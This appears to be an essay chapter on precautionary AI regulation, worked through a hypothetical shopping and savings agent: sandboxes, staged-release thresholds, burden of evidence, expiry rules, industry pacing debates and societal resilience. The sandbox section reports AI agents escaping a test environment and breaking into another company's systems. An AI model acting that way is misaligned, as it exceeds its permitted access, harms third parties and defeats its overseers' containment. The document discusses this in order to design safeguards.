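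| Sandbox | Uncertain harm from a specific use | Too small to provoke a reaction from markets | A supervised trial with one bank's customers |
| Staged release | Harm that shows up gradually as use grows | Gives little warning of sudden harm | 100,000 users, then a million, then 10 million |
| Moratorium | Catastrophic or irreversible harm that nothing lighter can contain | Forgoes all the benefits, and rivals may carry on | No agent moves savings until banks have run stress tests |

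The right measure depends on how the harm grows. If the agent overcharges each user by $2, a cap of 100,000 users limits the total to $200,000. But a cap doesn't reduce the loss of a user whom the agent talks into a ruinous investment. A limit on what the agent can invest in would help that user more.

### The European Commission's six criteria

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) gives six criteria for choosing a measure. The Commission wrote it partly to stop governments from using precaution as disguised protectionism. The document is guidance rather than law and covers the environment and human, animal and plant health, so it applies to savings and shops only by analogy.

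Before using the criteria, officials should get as complete a scientific evaluation as possible, including how uncertain each part is. Politicians then decide whether the risk is acceptable. They may choose to do nothing, and the Commission counts funding research and warning the public among the possible precautions they can take.

| Criterion | What it requires | Applied to the $500 daily limit |
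|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | The measure achieves the chosen level of protection and doesn't aim at zero risk | In the computed futures, the limit cut the share in which the bank failed from 34% to 25%, and a ban on transfers cut it only to 21% |
| Non-discrimination | Comparable cases get the same treatment | The limit binds every agent that moves savings, including the banks' own |
| Consistency | The measure resembles those in equivalent areas where the data are complete | Many banks already cap customers' daily online transfers |
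| Costs and benefits | Officials compare acting with not acting, over the short and long term, and look beyond money | The limit exempts rent and loan payments, because missing one could cost someone their home |
| Review | The measure changes as the science does | The regulator looks again after each stress test and each major model update |
| Responsibility for evidence | Someone has the job of filling the gaps | The company supplies copies of the agent, and banks supply withdrawal records |

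Proportionality here is close to Steel's version, but it depends on a level of protection that politicians have already chosen. A government determined to get the lowest possible figure could use the same results to justify the ban. The Commission still wants officials to consider less restrictive alternatives that protect people equally well, such as provisional limits or tighter controls, but accepts that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response.

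The Commission also warns against considering only immediate risks. If an effect won't surface for ten or twenty years, people can reduce it only at the time of exposure. Some second-order harms are like this. If young people never learn to compare prices because an agent always does it for them, a regulator who waits until the missing skill is obvious will be too late to protect them.

Consistency is the hardest criterion to apply to AI, because it assumes an equivalent area with complete data. The choice of comparison can decide the outcome. A transfer limit looks normal if the shopping agent is compared to a banking app, but a government might reasonably require a licence if the agent is compared to a financial adviser. It's hard to name any equivalent for a chatbot that millions of people confide in every night.

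The Commission gives public health more weight than economic considerations. This priority helps when a company's profits conflict with people's safety, but it doesn't help much with the shopping agent, where most of the losses on both sides are economic.

### Who has to produce the evidence

European law requires companies to get approval before selling medicines, pesticides or food additives. Lawmakers treat these products as hazardous until the company has done the scientific work to show otherwise. For most other products, consumers or public authorities have to demonstrate the danger. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary of the Commission's guidance, explains that authorities acting on the principle may instead require the producer to prove there is no danger, but only case by case.

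Regulators have good reason to ask more of AI developers than of most producers, because developers hold so much of the evidence. The company behind the shopping agent has the logs and can run a thousand copies of the agent overnight. A regulator would need the company's help to see the logs or run those copies. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) describes this imbalance of information as one cause of the evidence dilemma.

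Lawyers distinguish between the burden of producing evidence and the burden of persuasion, which determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. A regulator can put only the first on the company, which would have to run the tests and hand over the results, but an unclear result wouldn't automatically count against it. The regulator would then weigh how bad a false alarm would be against how bad a missed harm would be, as in the threshold formula.

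If the regulator makes the company prove that the agent is safe, it should name a standard the company can meet, such as "a shift of less than one percentage point towards products that pay commission, with 95% confidence".

The company can't produce all the evidence on second-order harms, though. Its logs don't record whether a small shop closed or whether a bank's other customers joined a run. Tax offices and banks have that information, so somebody needs the legal power to combine it with the company's data.

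Some companies will refuse to share unfavourable results. A regulator can then assume the worst plausible value for whatever they withhold. For example, if a company won't disclose how many agents move savings each day, the regulator could assume the agents all share one trigger. Any company whose true figure is better would then have a reason to disclose it.

### How a sandbox limits the cost of a mistake

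A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial of a real product with a limited number of customers for a limited time. The FCA opened an early one in Britain in 2016. A sandbox limits the losses from a mistake. If 2,000 people try the shopping agent with $5,000 of savings each, they can lose at most $10 million of savings in total, compared with $50 billion at full scale. In the threshold model, a missed harm during the trial does little damage, so the regulator can allow the trial on much weaker evidence of safety than a full release would need.

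Limiting a trial works only if it also limits the damage. For a specific use such as moving savings, the regulator can list who might lose money and cap the amounts. The regulator can't do the same for a general-purpose model, because nobody knows what the 2,000 people in the trial will use it for. If one of them uses it to attack a hospital's computers, capping the number of users does not limit the damage from that attack.

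Even a test environment can fail to contain a capable system. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) reports that in July 2026, AI agents in an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anyone running a sandbox for an AI agent should therefore limit which accounts and tools the agent can reach and how many people use it.

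Article 57 of the EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox. A company agrees on a plan with the authority supervising the sandbox, which can suspend the trial if serious risks emerge. Companies that follow the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoid fines under the Act but are still liable for damage to others. The original deadline was 2 August 2026. Spain started early and chose 12 high-risk systems for a trial in 2025. Other countries were slower, and in 2026 EU negotiators agreed to give governments another year. It's too early to say whether these sandboxes will catch harms that ordinary testing misses.

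### A staged release of the shopping agent

At some point the company has to try the agent on larger numbers of real people. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss Narayanan's idea that products such as travel-booking agents must fail in real conditions before they can learn from those failures. This slows development, because the data take time to collect and people may not want to be test subjects.

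The size of the first stage should depend on the smallest harm worth catching. Suppose the company decides in advance that it won't accept a one-point shift towards products that pay it commission, which would redirect $400 million a year at full scale. If 20% of purchases would go to such products anyway, the company has to distinguish 20% from 21%. The number of users it needs in each group is:

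n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.21 × 0.79) / 0.01² ≈ 25,600

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one-point shift. The formula counts one purchase per user, so no one's habits are counted twice. A first stage of 100,000 users, split evenly into two groups, raises the chance of detection to about 97%. One group would get the normal agent, and the other a version that has no information about which products pay commission.

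With groups of this size, the margin of error is about half a point either way, so 0.5 points is a natural dividing line. About 2.5% of harmless agents would land above it by chance, and about 2.5% of agents with a true one-point shift would land below it. If missing the harm is much worse than a false alarm, the company could lower the line to 0.3 points. It would then miss about 0.3% of harmful agents but wrongly stop about 12% of harmless ones.

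The savings test needs a lower threshold in the first stage. If 3% of the 100,000 agents move money each day, the expected number is 3,000, and the actual number will typically differ from that by about 54 if the agents decide independently. The warning sign suggested earlier for the full release was a typical gap of 5,000 instead of 540, roughly a ninefold increase. In the first stage, the same degree of similarity between agents would widen the gap only from 54 to about 73, because a weak correlation matters less in a smaller group, so anyone looking for a ninefold increase would miss it. Ninety days of data should be enough to tell 73 from 54, since the estimate would be off by only about 4 or 5.

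All the figures in the following plan are invented.

| Stage | Users | Continue if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, shopping, one month | 100,000, chosen at random | The measured shift is below 0.5 points | It is 0.5 points or more |
| 1, savings, 90 days | The same people, with the $500 limit | The typical daily gap, after allowing for paydays, is below 65, and simulated copies don't all react alike to false news about a bank | Either test fails |
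| 2, six months | 1 million, in a few regions | Small sellers' share of sales falls by less than 2 points more than in similar regions | It falls by 2 points more, or worse |
| 3, full release | 10 million | The typical daily gap stays below 5,000 | It reaches 5,000 |

"Stop" means the company admits no new users, switches off the function that failed and looks for the cause. If it can't fix the problem within 30 days, it withdraws that function. Before each stage, the company should rehearse pausing all transfers, because these conditions only work if someone can carry them out.

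Releasing the agent in stages delays its benefits for most users. If it is worth $400 million a year to 10 million users, each month in which only 100,000 of them have it costs the others about $33 million. The shopping test takes one month, because nearly everyone will have bought something by then, and the savings test takes three. The company should therefore be able to extend the shopping function to a million people while the savings test continues.

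The million users in the second stage should live in regions where they make up as large a share of shoppers as the company expects after full release. If they were spread thinly across the country, few sellers would adapt to the agent, and the company might wrongly conclude that sellers never would.

Some harms will appear only at full scale. In the earlier stress test, 400,000 customers of one bank used the agent and held $2 billion there. At 1% of that scale, 4,000 customers would hold $20 million, and if all their agents withdrew it on one morning, other customers probably wouldn't hear about it. The first stage can therefore show that the agents act alike, but not whether other people would panic. National manufacturers also probably won't redesign products for one region, and rivals may not release similar agents until this one succeeds. For these harms, the company has to rely on simulations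 and stress tests, and should keep the transfer limit after the full release.

### When a restriction should end

The Commission calls precautionary measures provisional, but their duration depends on the state of knowledge rather than a set date. Officials keep a measure as long as the evidence is inconclusive and the risk seems too high to impose on society. The Commission takes this partly from the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, which also obliges governments to look for the missing evidence. The Commission adds that tight budgets and other political priorities shouldn't excuse long delays in that search.

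Because AI models change so quickly, the evidence may never be complete, and a provisional limit could become permanent. A fixed expiry date would force a decision, but its effect depends on what happens if the research isn't done by then. If the limit lapses automatically, the company has a reason to stall the research, but if it continues automatically, the regulator has little reason to review it.

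A better rule would decide against whichever side failed to do its part. Suppose the $500 limit is due to expire 12 months after full release. The company must deliver its transfer data and the results of two stress tests by the ninth month, and if it doesn't, the limit stays. If it does, and the regulator hasn't published reasons for a renewal by the twelfth month, the limit lapses. Even then, the company could raise the limit in steps, to $1,000 and later $2,000, because savers and banks may come to depend on fast transfers, which would then be hard to take away.

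Permission to sell the agent should also expire. The tests covered one version of the model, so any function that a major update affects should return to the first stage.

### What competition does to voluntary precaution

Few laws yet require AI companies to do any of this, and much depends on what they do voluntarily. Anthropic's record is informative because the company has promised more than most and has explained why it changed its mind.

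In May 2025 Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model with stronger safeguards than it had used before. It made the model's weights harder to steal and added filters to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which links safeguards to what a model can do, required these measures only if the model had reached a certain level of danger. Anthropic hadn't established that the model had reached that level, but applied the safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule this out.

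In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to stop training more capable models if its safeguards weren't ready. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that such commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Another reason the company gave was that tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold.

By autumn, Anthropic's chief executive was asking the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom, and argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for a law, including risk assessments, audits, and outside evaluators who would work inside companies with access similar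 to an employee's. These evaluators would partly address the problem that developers hold all the evidence.

The most concrete proposal was a wait of 60 to 90 days between training a new frontier model and using it for internal AI research. Amodei wants to prevent a loop in which each model quickly builds a better one. Anthropic immediately adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed the first phase of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

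Critics mostly think this is far too little. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) test the proposal using the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI might speed up its own development. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37, whereas Amodei had hoped that pacing might add a year or two. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. The exact figures depend on many uncertain assumptions in the forecast, but the reason for the short delays doesn't, and any company with a recent AI model could work around the wait by continuing to use it.

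Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the car should stop, and that Amodei is proposing to slow it to 85. Even if six more generations of models came between the start of rapid self-improvement and dangerous capabilities, as Häggström supposes, six 14-day waits would total only 12 weeks.

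Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, is more sympathetic but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying to negotiate an international deal. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without falling behind.

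Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this optimism rather than arguing for it. The disagreement with Lifland depends largely on how long the safety research will take. A slowdown that binds only American companies might suffice if the research takes a year or two, but it will not last long enough if the research takes a decade.

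Amodei argues that competition can also encourage precaution. He describes a "race to the top", in which a company that behaves responsibly attracts staff and customers, and its rivals copy it. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his own account, and it's most plausible for practices that rivals can copy easily. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, which also speeds up the whole field by staying ahead.

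Anthropic's decisions suggest that companies facing competition will keep voluntary precautions that do little harm to their business. The 2025 safeguards left the company free to sell its model, whereas keeping the promise to pause might have meant giving up its place among the leaders. The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants in law. That might mean a company can't wait longer on its own, although it could be a small first trial. This is one company's record, and other companies may behave differently, but it's a good reason not to rely on a promise if keeping it would badly hurt the company's business.

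The maker of the shopping agent would face the same pressure. It might willingly publish its transfer totals, but it would be tempted to cut the 90-day savings test short if a rival planned to launch next month. A regulator who wants the test finished should require it of every company with a similar product.

### Resilience as rival or complement

Some researchers would put less effort into controlling releases and more into helping society cope with them. Régis and colleagues describe a guide for policymakers that three researchers wrote with support from Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. Because nobody can reliably predict the probability, timing or severity of many AI harms, the guide proposes that governments make society more resilient by reducing vulnerabilities, containing harm and staying able to adapt as they learn more.

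Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, give a fuller account of how this could work. They distinguish measures that change which AI capabilities exist or who gets them, such as staged release, from adaptation, which reduces the damage from whatever AI is already in use. Adaptation can come at three points. Using a false report about a bank as the example:

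- **Avoidance** makes the harmful use less likely. The government could prosecute people who spread false reports to trick agents into withdrawing money.
- **Defence** makes the use less likely to succeed. Agents could check a report against the regulator's announcements before moving anything.
- **Remedy** limits the damage afterwards. A central bank could lend to the bank, and deposit insurance could repay its customers.

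Bernardi and colleagues argue that restrictions will get harder to enforce as AI gets cheaper to build. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for about a tenth of that. Restrictions also block good uses. Removing a model's knowledge of viruses might hinder a terrorist, but it would also hinder medical researchers.

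Resilience may help a country compete. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects damaging AI accidents to become routine. He argues that countries should be compared by the benefit they get from AI after subtracting the damage from accidents, so a country that adopts AI later but handles accidents better could overtake one that started first. His scenarios are hypothetical and mostly ignore who within a country gains and who loses. This is a large omission for second-order harms, because a country could benefit overall while its small sellers went bankrupt.

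Resilience conflicts with precaution when a developer cites it as a reason to release now and let others adapt. Banks, shops and schools would then have to pay for defences against a product they didn't choose, and might not have them ready in time. Also, although deposit insurance can replace lost savings, other losses, such as deaths in an epidemic, are permanent.

Bernardi and colleagues more convincingly present adaptation as a complement to restrictions. A restriction gives others time to prepare, and a regulator can lift it once they have. With no limit on the agents, the bank in the earlier stress test could survive withdrawals of 15% by other customers if it held $7.7 billion of ready cash instead of $6 billion. A regulator could therefore promise to end the $500 limit once the banks most exposed to the agent hold that much more cash or have arranged an emergency loan. The company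 would then have a reason to help the banks prepare.

### Tying the pace to reversibility

On 16 November 2026 the European Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group published a joint statement, *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (Ethics Advice Mechanism). DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) reports that the Commission considered a joint statement from the two groups unusual. The advisers would let lower-risk applications move faster, but want stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse. They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that make them.

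The Mila guide is mainly about preparing society for harms that nobody can predict, while the advisers would also slow some deployments before the harm occurs. The two approaches differ more in emphasis than in principle, because the advisers also support incident reporting and learning from near misses, which build resilience. Reversibility is a sensible basis for choosing which approach to rely on. If people can recover quickly, resilience may be enough and a long delay is hard to justify. The case for going slowly is much stronger when they can't, because they won't get a second chance to adapt.

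This standard would also allow the agent's shopping function to spread faster than its savings function, which is more autonomous and could do lasting damage within hours.

Even the shopping function could become harder to withdraw as shops close and users get out of practice. The company should therefore check each year how users would manage without the agent, for instance by asking a few thousand volunteers to go a week without it. If more of them struggle each year, the company is losing the option of withdrawing the agent, and the next major update should have to pass a stricter test than the last one.
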